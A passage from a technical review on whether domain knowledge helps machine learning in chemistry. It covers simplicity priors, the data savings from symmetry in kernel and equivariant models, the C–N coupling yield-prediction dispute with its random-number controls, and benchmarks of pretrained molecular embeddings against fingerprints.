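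The theorem therefore doesn't make domain knowledge unnecessary. The best learner has all the available chemistry in q, and its advantage over one without that knowledge is largest when data are scarce. But instead of being built into the architecture, the chemistry could be in a database the learner consults, or in a pretrained model's parameters, which Ebtekar and colleagues also count as part of q. This fits the finding that general-purpose language models predicted chemical properties well from a few examples.

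The bound shows only that accessible alternatives will not do much better, so the predictions may still be inaccurate. It also assumes unlimited computing power. A real learner may have every chemistry textbook in q and still fail to work out which page is relevant.

### Simplicity in which language?

A program that is short in one language can be long in another. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually reply with the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter, so changing the language changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant that depends only on the two languages.

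Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large if the languages are chosen after the string. A 1,000-bit interpreter hardly matters for data with a complexity of a million bits. But the yes-or-no labels of 200 compounds take only 200 bits to write out in full, so a suitable language could make any labelling of them the simplest one. Similarly, a language with a built-in command for the cubic f₂ would make f₂ simpler than f₁.

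Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simplicity" can describe almost any preference. They respond by putting every language the learner has access to into q, where a short instruction can retrieve any of them. They then don't have to defend one language as the natural choice, but the result still depends on what people have already put into q. For instance, chemists have notations in which an aromatic ring takes a few characters. A learner that uses these will find rules about such rings simple, so its preference for simplicity already includes some knowledge of chemistry.

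### An ideal that no computer can run

Solomonoff induction is not computable, because nobody can determine in general which programs will eventually produce more output and which will run forever. More generally, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

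Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating their learner with ordinary compression programs, and others treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical systems can approach. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance. No computable approximation succeeds on all computable sequences, which is the property that made the ideal attractive. And for any existing method, however bad, one could choose a universal language and a time limit that make it count as an approximation.

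Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff induction. Its regret bound requires only that every program have some positive weight. Giving long programs more weight than some short ones would change the constants in the bound, but the method would still succeed in the long run. For a chemist with a few hundred measurements, the constants matter more than long-run success, and the theory gives no reason to think that short programs should have the smaller constants.

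Ebtekar and colleagues defend the ideal as a baseline. They think that their bound is a reasonable target for a general system with far more computing power than its specialised rivals, and that departures from it can help explain where real systems fall short. They say the evidence that today's models approximate it is preliminary.

### An assumption about the world

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that "simplicity" means different things in classical learning theory and in newer explanations of deep learning. In the classical theory, a set of rules is simple if it has a low VC dimension, and a theorem then guarantees that training error is close to true error, whether or not the world is simple. The newer explanations are about the simplicity of individual rules, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for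 these. They conclude that a preference for simple rules is a substantive assumption about which rules are likely to be true.

The bound that Goldblum and colleagues used for their image networks resembles such a theorem in that it applies to individual models and is valid whatever the data are. But it is informative only if a model that fits the data also compresses well, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this depends on the problem. On random labels, a model that fits perfectly has to be about as long as the labels, so the bound is useless.

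Goldblum and colleagues can reply that they checked the assumption and that real labels do compress. That is a fair answer to someone who wants evidence, although they admit they cannot be sure the assumption holds for all datasets, but it doesn't explain why it holds. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations. The world itself may be simple, but they find this hard to defend in such a general form. The way people collect and organise data may make simple patterns easier to find. Or the assumption may hold in some fields for reasons specific to those fields.

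*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the last possibility some support. It argues that the preference for simplicity is not useful everywhere. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the paper traces this preference to the ReLU activation function, a standard component of neural networks, and finds that networks with ReLU are close to optimal for classifying images but not for tasks such as learning from tables.

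This is compatible with the success of image networks on tables, because a learner can do much better than chance even with the wrong bias for the task. It also matters in chemistry, where a list of molecular descriptors is a table. A chemist who relies on a general preference for simplicity would have to check whether it suits the property in question, as with any other bias.

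## Mathematical results on how much data a correct constraint saves

Domain knowledge sometimes supplies a constraint that is certainly true. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy. The no-free-lunch theorems cannot show how much such a constraint helps, because they average over both problems that satisfy it and problems that violate it. Other theorems assume the constraint is true and show how much data it saves.

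### Three positions on a ring

Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms. Let every second carbon carry either hydrogen (0) or chlorine (1), and let the other three carry hydrogen. A three-bit string, from 000 to 111, then describes each compound. A learner with no built-in assumptions about rings has to consider 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling the eight strings yes or no.

Turning the ring or flipping it over exchanges the three positions, so 001, 010 and 100 are all the same molecule, chlorobenzene. A property of the molecule can therefore depend only on how many digits are 1. That number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 labellings.

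Suppose the learner has seen the labels of 000, 001, 010, 100, 011 and 101. Without the constraint, 110 and 111 could each have either label. With it, 110 must have the same label as 011 and 101, so only the label of 111 is unknown. If the remaining labellings are equally likely, the constraint reduces the expected error on the two unseen strings from 1/2 to 1/4. With the constraint, the labels of 000, 001 and 011 alone would have given the learner the same information as all six examples.

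The same constraint can mislead. Adding an OH group to one of the other carbons turns benzene into phenol. The OH group is next to the first two positions and opposite the third, so the three positions are no longer equivalent. Suppose the label is whether more than half of the molecules lose their OH hydrogen in neutral water. The answer is no for the six strings the learner has seen, and yes for 110 and 111. A learner that still counts chlorines will label 110 "no", and nothing in its training data contradicts this. Because the bias is hard, the learner must give 011, 101 and 110 the same label, so even seeing all eight labels would not help.

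Phenol still satisfies the weaker constraint that exchanging the first two positions changes nothing. This leaves six different compounds and 2⁶ = 64 labellings. A learner with this constraint would correctly leave the labels of both 110 and 111 open.

### What an exact symmetry saves

A set of transformations is a *group* if combining any two of them, or undoing any one, always gives a transformation in the set. The six reorderings of three positions form a finite group, and the rotations of a molecule in space form a continuous one.

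Early theorems about symmetry mostly gave upper limits on a constrained learner's error. Such limits don't prove that the constraint helps, because an unconstrained learner might find a symmetric rule anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved a definite gain. They take any rule f and replace its prediction for x with the average of its predictions for all transformed versions of x. The averaged rule f̄ is invariant. Suppose that the true function is invariant too, that transforming the inputs does not change their distribution, and that the noise in the labels averages zero and is independent of the inputs. Under squared error,

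error of f − error of f̄ = average of (f(x) − f̄(x))².

The right side is positive unless f was already invariant.

For linear rules they calculate the gain exactly. Let there be d independent, normally distributed inputs, n training examples, and label noise with variance σ². If n is greater than d + 1, averaging the ordinary least-squares rule lowers its expected error by

σ² a / (n − d − 1),

where a is the number of dimensions that the constraint removes from the d-dimensional space of linear rules. If the order of the inputs is irrelevant, all d weights must be equal, so a = d − 1. If the only symmetry is that one input can change sign, that input's weight must be zero, so a = 1.

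With 20 inputs, 40 examples and σ² = 1, least squares has an expected error of 20/19 above the noise. Order invariance reduces this error by 1, to 1/19, while the sign symmetry reduces it by only 1/19. With 1,900 examples, order invariance reduces the error by only about 0.01. The size of the group also poorly predicts the gain. Twenty inputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ reorderings, but invariance to just the 20 cyclic shifts, which move every input along by the same number of places, already forces all the weights to be equal.

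In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) study how kernel ridge regression learns nonlinear rules with many inputs. This method predicts a label from a new case's similarity to each training example and penalizes complicated rules. Their main example is a row of d pixels whose label does not change under cyclic shifts. To learn a polynomial of degree ℓ, an ordinary kernel needs more than about d^ℓ examples, and a kernel with the symmetry built in needs about d times fewer. In a simulation with d = 30 and a quadratic target, the error fell at a sample size of order d (roughly 30 examples) with the symmetry and d² (roughly 900) without it.

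Averaging an ordinary kernel's predictions after training gives no significant gain in this setting. This is consistent with Elesedy and Zaidi's formula. The kernel has learned the low-degree part of the target, which is symmetric, so its predictions have little asymmetry for averaging to remove. Its remaining error comes from the higher-degree part, which it has not learned.

### A worked example with methane

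Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, cover both finite and continuous groups. They assume that the target is smooth and exactly invariant, and that the inputs are a random sample from a smooth, bounded space. The error above the noise then falls in proportion to

(σ²V / n)^(s / (s + d/2)).

Here s measures the smoothness of the target, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space when inputs related by the symmetry are treated as a single point. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

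A finite group divides V by the number of transformations in the group, |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. A continuous group can lower d by up to the group's own dimension. Lowering d changes the exponent, so the advantage grows with more data.

Methane has one carbon and four hydrogens, so 15 coordinates describe the positions of its atoms. The hydrogens can trade places in 4! = 24 ways. Building in this symmetry makes 1,000 examples as useful as 24,000 without it. If s = 9, the exponent is 9/(9 + 7.5) = 6/11, so the symmetry lowers the error by a factor of 24^(6/11), or about 5.7, at any sample size.

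Translations and rotations have three dimensions each, so building them in lowers d from 15 to 9 and raises the exponent to 9/(9 + 4.5) = 2/3. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 32 times as much data, instead of 68 times without the constraint. Cutting it to a hundredth takes 1,000 times as much, instead of about 4,600. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) also reports scaling exponents that depend on the architecture, measured in experiments on interatomic potentials.

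The methane figures are an idealisation. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's example for sets of points places them in a periodic cube. Most rotations do not map this cube onto itself, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) also finds that the gain from a finite group approaches the full factor of |G| only as the sample grows. Ten identical atoms can be reordered in 3.6 million ways, but a chemist who builds in this symmetry should not expect a few hundred measurements to be as informative as a billion without it. Mei and colleagues give an example of an infinite group that saves only a factor of d.

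### Symmetries that hold only partly

All these gains require the symmetry to be exact. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) also covers models that respect only some of a group's transformations, or respect them with an error of up to ε. Let λ be the fraction of the transformations that the model respects. In the phenol example, two of the six reorderings leave the molecule unchanged (keeping every position as it is, and exchanging the first two), so the correct λ is 1/3.

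Their limit on the total error has a part that grows with λ and a part that shrinks. For a finite group, enough data and ε = 0, these parts are

C² λ^(2/g) + C₁ / √(nλ),

where g is a measure of the group's dimension and C and C₁ are constants. The left term is approximation error, since a model with more imposed symmetry can express fewer functions. The right term is estimation error, which falls because the symmetry makes each example more informative. For rotations about one axis in many small steps, g = 1, and the sum is smallest when λ is proportional to n^(−1/5). A hundred times more data would therefore lower the best λ by a factor of about 2.5.

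A chemist cannot use the formula to decide how much symmetry to impose, however, because C depends on how quickly the true function can vary, not on how badly it violates the symmetry. Even for a perfectly symmetric target, the optimum given by the formula may be less than full symmetry. Petrache and Trivedi prove a sharper intermediate result that does depend on the violation, but using it requires knowing the true function. They acknowledge that their limits are not tight and that their theory does not cover the group of all reorderings, which is important for molecules.

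### Why a true constraint can make training harder

The theorems on data savings apply to methods that reliably find the best-fitting rule. Neural network training, however, adjusts weights in small steps and may stop at a poor solution, and a constraint can make this more likely.

One drawback of enforcing a constraint is that it can limit what a network of a given size can express. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, prove that a constrained two-layer network can be worse than an unconstrained one of the same size, even if the target is exactly invariant. For example, a single ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other. If changing the sign of every input must leave the output unchanged, the unit can only output zero everywhere. Two mirror-image units together can satisfy the constraint without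 outputting zero everywhere. For a finite group G, making the network |G| times larger is enough to compensate, and Chen and colleagues show that the enlarged network still has fewer free dimensions than the original unconstrained one.

*A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) identifies a problem that a larger network does not necessarily solve. In a network with three interchangeable inputs and three hidden units, the symmetry allows each hidden unit one weight, p, for its own input and another, q, for both of the other inputs. If p = q, the three hidden units are identical and receive identical updates, so training can never separate them. The line p = q divides the possible weights into two halves, and training by sufficiently small steps therefore cannot cross from one half to the other.

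Xie and Smidt tested this by training a small network to copy another with the same architecture, so a perfect solution existed. From starting points in the wrong half, training settled on a worse solution. When they removed the constraint, a stuck network could escape, and it ended up with the correct weights in a different order. The final network was symmetric again, but training had to pass through asymmetric networks to reach it. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) points out that changing the training algorithm leaves the set of solutions unchanged but can affect which one training reaches. Xie and Smidt's analysis covers networks whose symmetries reorder the hidden units, but not the tensor-product architectures common in interatomic potentials.

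Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, relax the constraint only during training. They add a symmetry-breaking signal to the input and shrink it to zero by the end of training. This raised the accuracy of VN-PointNet, a rotation-invariant network, from 67.5% to 79.6% at classifying randomly rotated 3D shapes. The finished model had the same architecture and exact symmetry as the ordinary version, so the improvement must have come from training. A stronger network, VN-DGCNN, went from 88.3% to 88.6% at best, which is within the variation between runs. Michaeli and colleagues say the reason for the benefit is still unclear.

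Removing a constraint permanently is riskier than removing it temporarily. In another comparison, a network given information about each shape's orientation classified 88.0% of upright shapes correctly, against 83.7% for a strictly symmetric network. When the shapes were rotated in ways this information did not reflect, the first network's accuracy fell to 14.8%, while the symmetric network's stayed at 83.6%. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) proposes a training procedure that detects whether the data violate the symmetry and relaxes the final model's symmetry constraint only if they do.

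### How many copies would teach each symmetry

A designer can also leave a symmetry out of the model and teach it by data augmentation. For kernel ridge regression with a finite group G, Mei and colleagues cite a proof that training on all |G| transformed copies of every example gives exactly the same predictions as building the symmetry in. Training on the copies takes much more computation but no new measurements. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but the number of copies is still a rough guide to how hard a symmetry is to learn.

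Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate this number for each symmetry of an interatomic potential. They assume that a potential changes substantially over about 0.1 Å (1 ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). A model that is right for one copy should then be nearly right for any other copy whose atoms are displaced from the first by much less than 0.1 Å, so copies spaced about 0.1 Å apart are enough.

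| Symmetry | Calculation | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in a periodic 10 Å cell | (10 / 0.1)³ | about 10⁶ |
| Translation without a periodic cell | Unlimited positions | Infinite |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30! | about 3 × 10³² |
| Rotation | 4π × 4² / 0.1² | about 20,000 |
| Inversion | The structure and its inverted copy | 2 |

The rotation figure is the surface area of a sphere with a radius of 4 Å, divided by the area of a square 0.1 Å wide. Bigi and colleagues take 4 Å as the distance to the farthest atom that matters much within one layer of the network.

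These figures help explain why nearly all modern graph-based potentials build in symmetry under reordering and translation, while several recent ones leave rotation to be learned, as Bigi and colleagues did in their models. Translation symmetry takes designers almost no effort to build in, because a network that uses only the relative positions of nearby atoms has it automatically.

The rotation estimate is probably too low, because it covers only the directions in which one atom can lie. The rest of the structure can still turn about that direction. At 4 Å from the axis, a full turn is about 25 Å long, or 250 steps of 0.1 Å. Including these turns gives about 5 million copies, more than for translation in the periodic cell, so the number of copies cannot be the only reason rotation is learnable. Bigi and colleagues mention two other reasons. Large datasets already contain similar atomic environments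 in many orientations, and users can reduce any remaining error by averaging predictions over a grid of rotations.

Energy conservation does not fit this scheme, because it does not produce new labelled copies. It requires the forces to be the derivatives of a single energy function. As a result, if moving atom A slightly to the right changes the upward force on atom B, then moving B upward by the same amount must change the rightward force on A equally. For 30 atoms, the rates at which the forces change with position form a 90 × 90 table that must be symmetric about its diagonal. Bigi and colleagues count 8,010 constraints, which is 90 × 89, but counting each pair of matching entries once gives 4,005.

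A model that computes an energy and differentiates it satisfies all of these constraints automatically. For a model that predicts forces directly, a designer could add a penalty for asymmetry in the table, but Bigi and colleagues think this requires too much computation in practice. Such models have to learn approximate conservation from training structures that are geometrically close.

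## Experiments on chemical knowledge in the input features

A simple way to test whether chemical knowledge helps is to keep the data and the learning method fixed and change only the description of each molecule. The description can range from an arbitrary label with no chemistry in it to a set of numbers from quantum-mechanical calculations, with fingerprints somewhere in between.

### Building a circular fingerprint

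The most widely used fingerprint is the extended-connectivity fingerprint (ECFP), also called the Morgan or circular fingerprint. It records what surrounds each atom. *Kernel Methods for Predicting Yields of Chemical Reactions* (Haywood, Redshaw and colleagues) describes the procedure, which is short enough to follow by hand for ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH. Hydrogens don't count as separate atoms, leaving two carbons and an oxygen.

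1. Give each atom a number that depends on its element, its mass, its hydrogens, its other neighbours and whether it is in a ring. All three atoms in ethanol get different numbers. The first carbon has three hydrogens and one other neighbour, the second has two of each, and the oxygen has one of each.
2. Combine each atom's number with those of its neighbours and the types of bond between them. This gives three new numbers, which stand for larger pieces: the two carbons, the second carbon with the oxygen, and the whole chain.
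3. Repeat until the pieces reach a chosen radius. In ethanol another round adds nothing new, because the only larger piece is the whole chain, which is already on the list.
4. Fold the six numbers into a list of fixed length. Haywood and colleagues used 512 positions. Dividing a piece's number by 512 leaves a remainder, which gives its position, so a piece numbered 100,005 goes to position 165.

A binary fingerprint has a 1 at each position where a piece landed, and a count fingerprint has the number of pieces that landed there. Decane and undecane are straight chains of ten and eleven carbons, and undecane boils about 22 °C higher. Within two bonds of any atom they contain the same kinds of pieces, so at that radius their binary fingerprints are identical, but their count fingerprints differ.

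This procedure uses very little chemical knowledge. Its designers had to decide which facts about an atom to record and that near neighbours matter, but not which pieces of a molecule affect toxicity or solubility. Other fingerprints use more chemical knowledge. MACCS keys, for example, check a molecule for 166 predefined fragments.

### Quantum-chemical descriptors

Quantum-chemical descriptors are computed by modeling how a molecule's electrons behave, usually with an approximation called density functional theory (DFT). Some are properties of the whole molecule, such as the energy of its lowest unoccupied orbital, which indicates how readily the molecule accepts electrons. Others are properties of a single atom, such as its electric charge or its NMR shift, a measure of how the surrounding electrons shield its nucleus from a magnetic field. Single-atom descriptors only work for molecules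 that have some atoms in common, because a descriptor like "the charge on the ring oxygen" has to refer to the corresponding atom in each molecule.

Such descriptors are most attractive when there are very few measurements. *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021) reviews an earlier study by the same group of a nickel-catalysed reaction that used phosphine ligands, molecules that attach to the metal and tune its behaviour. The usual measure of a ligand's size, its cone angle, did not explain the yields with the first 13 ligands. A linear model worked better once the chemists added the share of space around the metal that the ligand fills and a measure of the ligand's electric potential. The model then passed a test on three new ligands. No general-purpose network could learn much from 13 examples, but three ligands is a small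 test, and trying several descriptors on so few points makes a lucky fit more likely.

### The dispute over C–N coupling

A 2018 dispute involving the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction showed how hard it is to tell whether a model is using the chemistry in its input. In this reaction, a palladium catalyst joins an amine to an aryl halide, an aromatic ring that carries an atom such as chlorine or bromine, by forming a carbon–nitrogen bond. The reaction is important in drug synthesis, but it often fails on molecules that contain certain rings, including isoxazoles.

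In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018), Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues used a robot to run the reaction with every combination of 15 aryl halides, 4 ligands, 3 bases and 23 isoxazole additives. They excluded the control reactions and one additive whose descriptors they could not calculate, which left 3,955 measured yields.

Their software computed 120 descriptors for each reaction, 19 of which described the additive. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 70% of the reactions. On the other 30%, it had an R² of 0.92, which is the share of the variation in yields that its predictions account for. A perfect model has an R² of 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative value. On eight additives absent from the training data, the R² was 0.83.

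Four of the five most influential descriptors concerned the additive. These descriptors suggested that isoxazoles that readily accept electrons were reacting with the palladium. A laboratory test confirmed this reaction for one such isoxazole.

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser read an early online version of the paper. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Chuang found flaws in key graphs and tables within days, and the two helped the original team fix minor bugs in its code. As a control, they then replaced each molecule's descriptors with random numbers and trained the same algorithm again. The predictions were almost as good. In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018), they argued that the study's design could not distinguish a model that used chemistry from one that used random numbers.

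Random numbers can predict yields when used as input features because each molecule keeps the same numbers in every reaction, which lets a model identify it. Each additive appears in about 180 reactions, and a random split puts about 126 of those in the training set. Suppose additive A gives a 60% yield with one base and 40% with another, and additive B gives 30% with the first base. A model can assume the same 20-point drop for B and guess about 10% with the second base, without any chemical information about either additive.

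The eight new additives should have been a harder test, because a new molecule's random numbers carry no information. But a learner can ignore those numbers and still predict well if the new additive behaves like an average one. The choice of additives also mattered. The reactions came from three plates, each with its own additives, and the original team had trained on two and tested on the third. Haywood and colleagues say that the descriptor model did much worse with other choices of plates.

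The original team replied with a new test. They ranked the additives by average yield, kept the best and worst for training, and split the rest into four test sets by taking every fourth additive. Jesús Estrada of that team told Chemistry World that a fair test needs extreme outcomes, because the random models can't predict those. The model using the descriptors had an average R² of 0.69 on the four sets. Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues reported in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* that their model significantly outperformed the random ones on molecules outside the training data.

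Three years later, the same laboratory published a stricter test of its method, with less favourable results. Żurański and colleagues left out one additive at a time, trained on all the others, and predicted every reaction that contained the missing one. The descriptors improved on random numbers by 2–6%, a gain that Żurański and colleagues said "will not make the model more useful for prediction". The typical error ranged from 5 percentage points for some additives to 25 for others.

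They repeated the test on 740 reactions that replace an alcohol group with fluorine and found no significant difference between nine methods. One method used random numbers, and another averaged the yields of the other alcohols under the same conditions.

The small improvement on the C–N data still helped explain the reaction. When Żurański and colleagues replaced the descriptors of one component at a time with random numbers, predictions became clearly worse only for the additive's descriptors. The most important of these was the NMR shift of one carbon in the isoxazole ring. Most additives with a low shift have a hydrogen on that carbon, and these additives tended to give low yields. This suggested that palladium helps such isoxazoles rearrange into compounds that poison the reaction. When the chemists added a compound of the kind this rearrangement would produce, it severely inhibited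 the reaction.

### What a meaningless control measures

Keiser concluded from the random numbers only that "this machine learning study has failed to prove" that chemical features matter, not that they are irrelevant. Chuang and Keiser recommend such controls more generally in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, because learning algorithms readily exploit artefacts of an experiment.

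The control is needed because a learner can score well by using whatever patterns it finds in the data, including which molecules appear together in the table. In the C–N experiment, labels without any chemistry gave an R² of 0.89 on a random split, only 0.03 below the 0.92 that the descriptors gave. Without the control, a reader could easily credit the whole 0.92 to quantum chemistry.

Ranking descriptors by importance does not show that they have a real relationship to the yield. *Prediction of chemical reaction yields using deep learning* (Schwaller, Vaucher and colleagues, 2021) reports that after Chuang and Keiser shuffled the yields, which destroys any real relationship, the random forest still rated the additive's descriptors as the most important on average. For data from chemical plants, Vallerio, del Rio Chanona and Navarro-Brull suggest adding columns of random noise to the real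 measurements, as a reference for judging which measurements matter.

*Building a Generalizable Model for Ni-Photoredox Cross-Electrophile Coupling* (2025) combines DFT descriptors with fingerprints and reports, based on an analysis of feature importance, that descriptors related to the reaction mechanism were crucial for predictions on new aryl bromides. This analysis gives a reason to expect the descriptors to help, but retraining the model with random numbers in their place would be a more direct test.

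### Learned inputs on the same reactions

Schwaller and colleagues tried an input that nobody had designed for predicting yields. They wrote each reaction as a SMILES string and gave it to a transformer pretrained on reaction strings. These are the R² values they list for the C–N data, including earlier results from other groups:

| Test | DFT descriptors | Labels only | Several fingerprints | Text model |
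|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, 70% for training | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Random split, 10% for training | 0.77 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Random split, 5% for training | 0.68 | – | – | 0.61 |
| Random split, 2.5% for training | 0.59 | – | – | 0.45 |
| New additives, average of four tests | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The text model beat the descriptors when trained on 395 or more reactions and lost when trained on 197 or fewer. We would expect this if knowledge of electrons substitutes for data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input, because the text model also uses a different learner and was pretrained on many other reactions. It also did worse on the hardest of the four additive tests, with an R² of 0.49 against 0.54 for the descriptors.

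Structural inputs can predict yields better than quantum-chemical (DFT) descriptors, even with the same type of learner. Haywood and colleagues compared the two using support vector regression, which predicts a yield from a reaction's similarity to the training examples. Fingerprints and molecular graphs did better than DFT descriptors whichever component of the reaction was new. Probst describes a fingerprint that keeps only the fragments found in either the reactants or the products, but not both. On data from high-throughput experiments, it did at least as well as DFT descriptors and learned inputs.

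### When quantum chemistry helps a graph network

A graph network already receives the atoms and bonds, so quantum-chemical descriptors add less information to its input than they would to a bare label. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *When Do Quantum Mechanical Descriptors Help Graph Neural Networks*, tested this by adding descriptors of atoms, bonds and whole molecules to such a network, using datasets of several hundred to hundreds of thousands of data points. The descriptors helped mostly on the small datasets, provided that they were accurate and correlated well with the target property. In other cases they required extra computation for no benefit, or added noise that made the predictions worse.

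The amount of computation is a serious drawback, because screening a million candidates would require a million calculations. A second network can be trained to predict the descriptors instead, so that the quantum chemistry enters through the training data and new molecules need no calculation. The data released with the study, *Dataset, splits, models, and scripts for the QM descriptors prediction* (2024), include 37 descriptors for 64,921 molecules, calculated with six versions of DFT.

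### Pretrained networks against fingerprints

Many groups have pretrained networks on large collections of molecules to produce an *embedding*, a list of numbers describing a molecule that other learners can use as input. In *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) compared 24 such networks with four traditional inputs on 25 datasets, each for predicting a yes-or-no property such as toxicity. They trained the same three simple classifiers on each embedding without training the networks further, so differences in the scores came mainly from the embeddings.

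They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%. Some of the averages were:

| Input | What the network learned to do in pretraining | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CheMeleon | Predict Mordred descriptors | 81.2% |
| R-MAT | Reconstruct hidden parts of molecules, then predict descriptors | 80.9% |
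| CDDD | Translate between SMILES strings for the same molecule | 80.6% |
| Mordred descriptors | No network | 80.2% |
| ECFP count fingerprint | No network | 80.0% |
| GEM | Predict 3D geometry and fingerprint bits | 74.4% |
| ContextPred | Match parts of a molecule with their surroundings | 72.1% |

Praski and colleagues counted how often each input beat ECFP by more than one percentage point. By their main statistical test, one network, CheMeleon, was better than ECFP, seven were practically equivalent and sixteen were worse. CheMeleon won on 12 datasets, tied on 11 and lost on 2, but its advantage was inconclusive under a stricter rule. On eight of the datasets, nothing beat ECFP.

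The pretraining data for one network, CLAMP, included measured activities that also appeared as answers in the benchmark. Praski and colleagues retrained CLAMP without the benchmark's molecules, and the retrained version performed worse than ECFP.

The four networks with a better average rank than ECFP were all trained to predict descriptors that chemists designed. Praski and colleagues conclude that "domain-specific knowledge and tailored model modifications are essential" for chemical data. Their best evidence is a comparison of two versions of ChemBERTa, which takes SMILES strings as input. One version was trained to fill in hidden characters and the other to predict 200 descriptors. The descriptor version did better at every model size and with every classifier.

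Calling chemical knowledge "essential" overstates the case, however. CDDD learned only to translate between strings, yet it was practically equivalent to ECFP, with a slightly higher average. GEM has some of the strongest chemical and geometric assumptions of any network in the benchmark, and it performed among the worst. ECFP is also weak evidence for the value of expert knowledge, because the procedure that builds it needs little chemistry. Its success shows that a simple and fairly general description is hard to beat on small datasets.

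The benchmark also provides little evidence about networks that continue to train on the task at hand. Praski and colleagues left out such training partly because a large network easily overfits a small dataset. McGibbon and colleagues point out that a learned input can in principle keep any information in the molecule, whereas a fingerprint keeps only predefined features. With enough labelled examples, further training could therefore favour the networks.

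### Random and scaffold splits

A *random split* assigns molecules to the training and test sets at random, so most test molecules have close relatives in the training set. A *scaffold split* groups molecules by scaffold, which is a molecule's rings and the links between them, without the side chains. All molecules with the same scaffold go into the same set, so a model has to predict properties for ring systems it has not seen.

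Aspirin, ibuprofen and paracetamol all have a single benzene ring as their scaffold, so a scaffold split would put them in the same set even though they are quite different drugs. Pyridine differs from benzene by one atom in the ring, yet it counts as a new scaffold. A scaffold split therefore only roughly imitates what happens when chemists move on to new compounds, but it is usually closer than a random split.

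Which features perform better can depend on how the data are split. In the C–N data, fingerprints scored slightly higher than DFT descriptors on a random split (0.93 versus 0.92). On new additives, they scored lower (0.60 versus 0.69) and did hardly better than labels without any chemistry. Descriptors looked almost useless on the random split because models could score well there by memorizing each molecule's usual effect.

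Yields are much harder to predict for some new molecules than for others. *Prediction of chemical reaction yields with large-scale multi-view pre-training* reports results for the same text model on the C–N data, including splits by type of halide. The model had an R² of 0.80 on the bromide split and −0.43 on the chloride split. Depending on the test set, the same input can therefore appear to work very well or to give worse predictions than guessing the mean yield every time.

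### Noise and small samples

The number of measurements can overstate how much evidence a test provides. The C–N dataset has 3,955 reactions but only 22 additives, so a test of how well descriptors carry over to new additives has 22 cases, and one or two unusual additives can change the result.

Scaffold splits have the same problem. In a follow-up to their benchmark, Praski and colleagues used 11 more datasets, splitting each by scaffold into five parts and using each part in turn as the test set. CheMeleon's average AUROC was 82.1% and ECFP's was 81.0%. On an eye corrosion dataset, CheMeleon led by 2.9 points, but the standard deviation across the five parts was 8 points for CheMeleon and 10 for ECFP. CheMeleon's estimated advantage on a new dataset was about 0.7 points, and the statistical test was inconclusive about whether it was better than ECFP or merely equivalent.

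Errors in the labels also limit how well a model can perform with any input features. Yields in the C–N data have a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, judging from the published errors. If yields from repeated runs of the same reaction had a standard deviation of 15 points, even a perfect model could not exceed an R² of about 0.7. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues, 2026) notes that dosing errors, uneven stirring and sensor drift affect even automated experiments.

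Yields from published reactions are much noisier than this. Schwaller and colleagues trained their text model on yields from patents, where different laboratories had used different equipment and often left conditions unreported. Its R² was 0.12 for gram-scale reactions and 0.20 for smaller ones. Very similar reactions often had very different yields. When labels are this noisy, good and bad inputs can score nearly the same, so a tie is weak evidence that the chemistry doesn't matter.

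### New information or a better bias?

These experiments include two kinds of comparison, and only one directly tests the advice to build in domain knowledge. A random label contains nothing about a molecule's structure, so replacing it with descriptors gives the learner new information. An improvement then shows that the molecule's chemistry matters and that the learner can use it. Hardly anyone doubts that the chemistry matters, and a plain drawing of the molecule might have worked as well as the descriptors.

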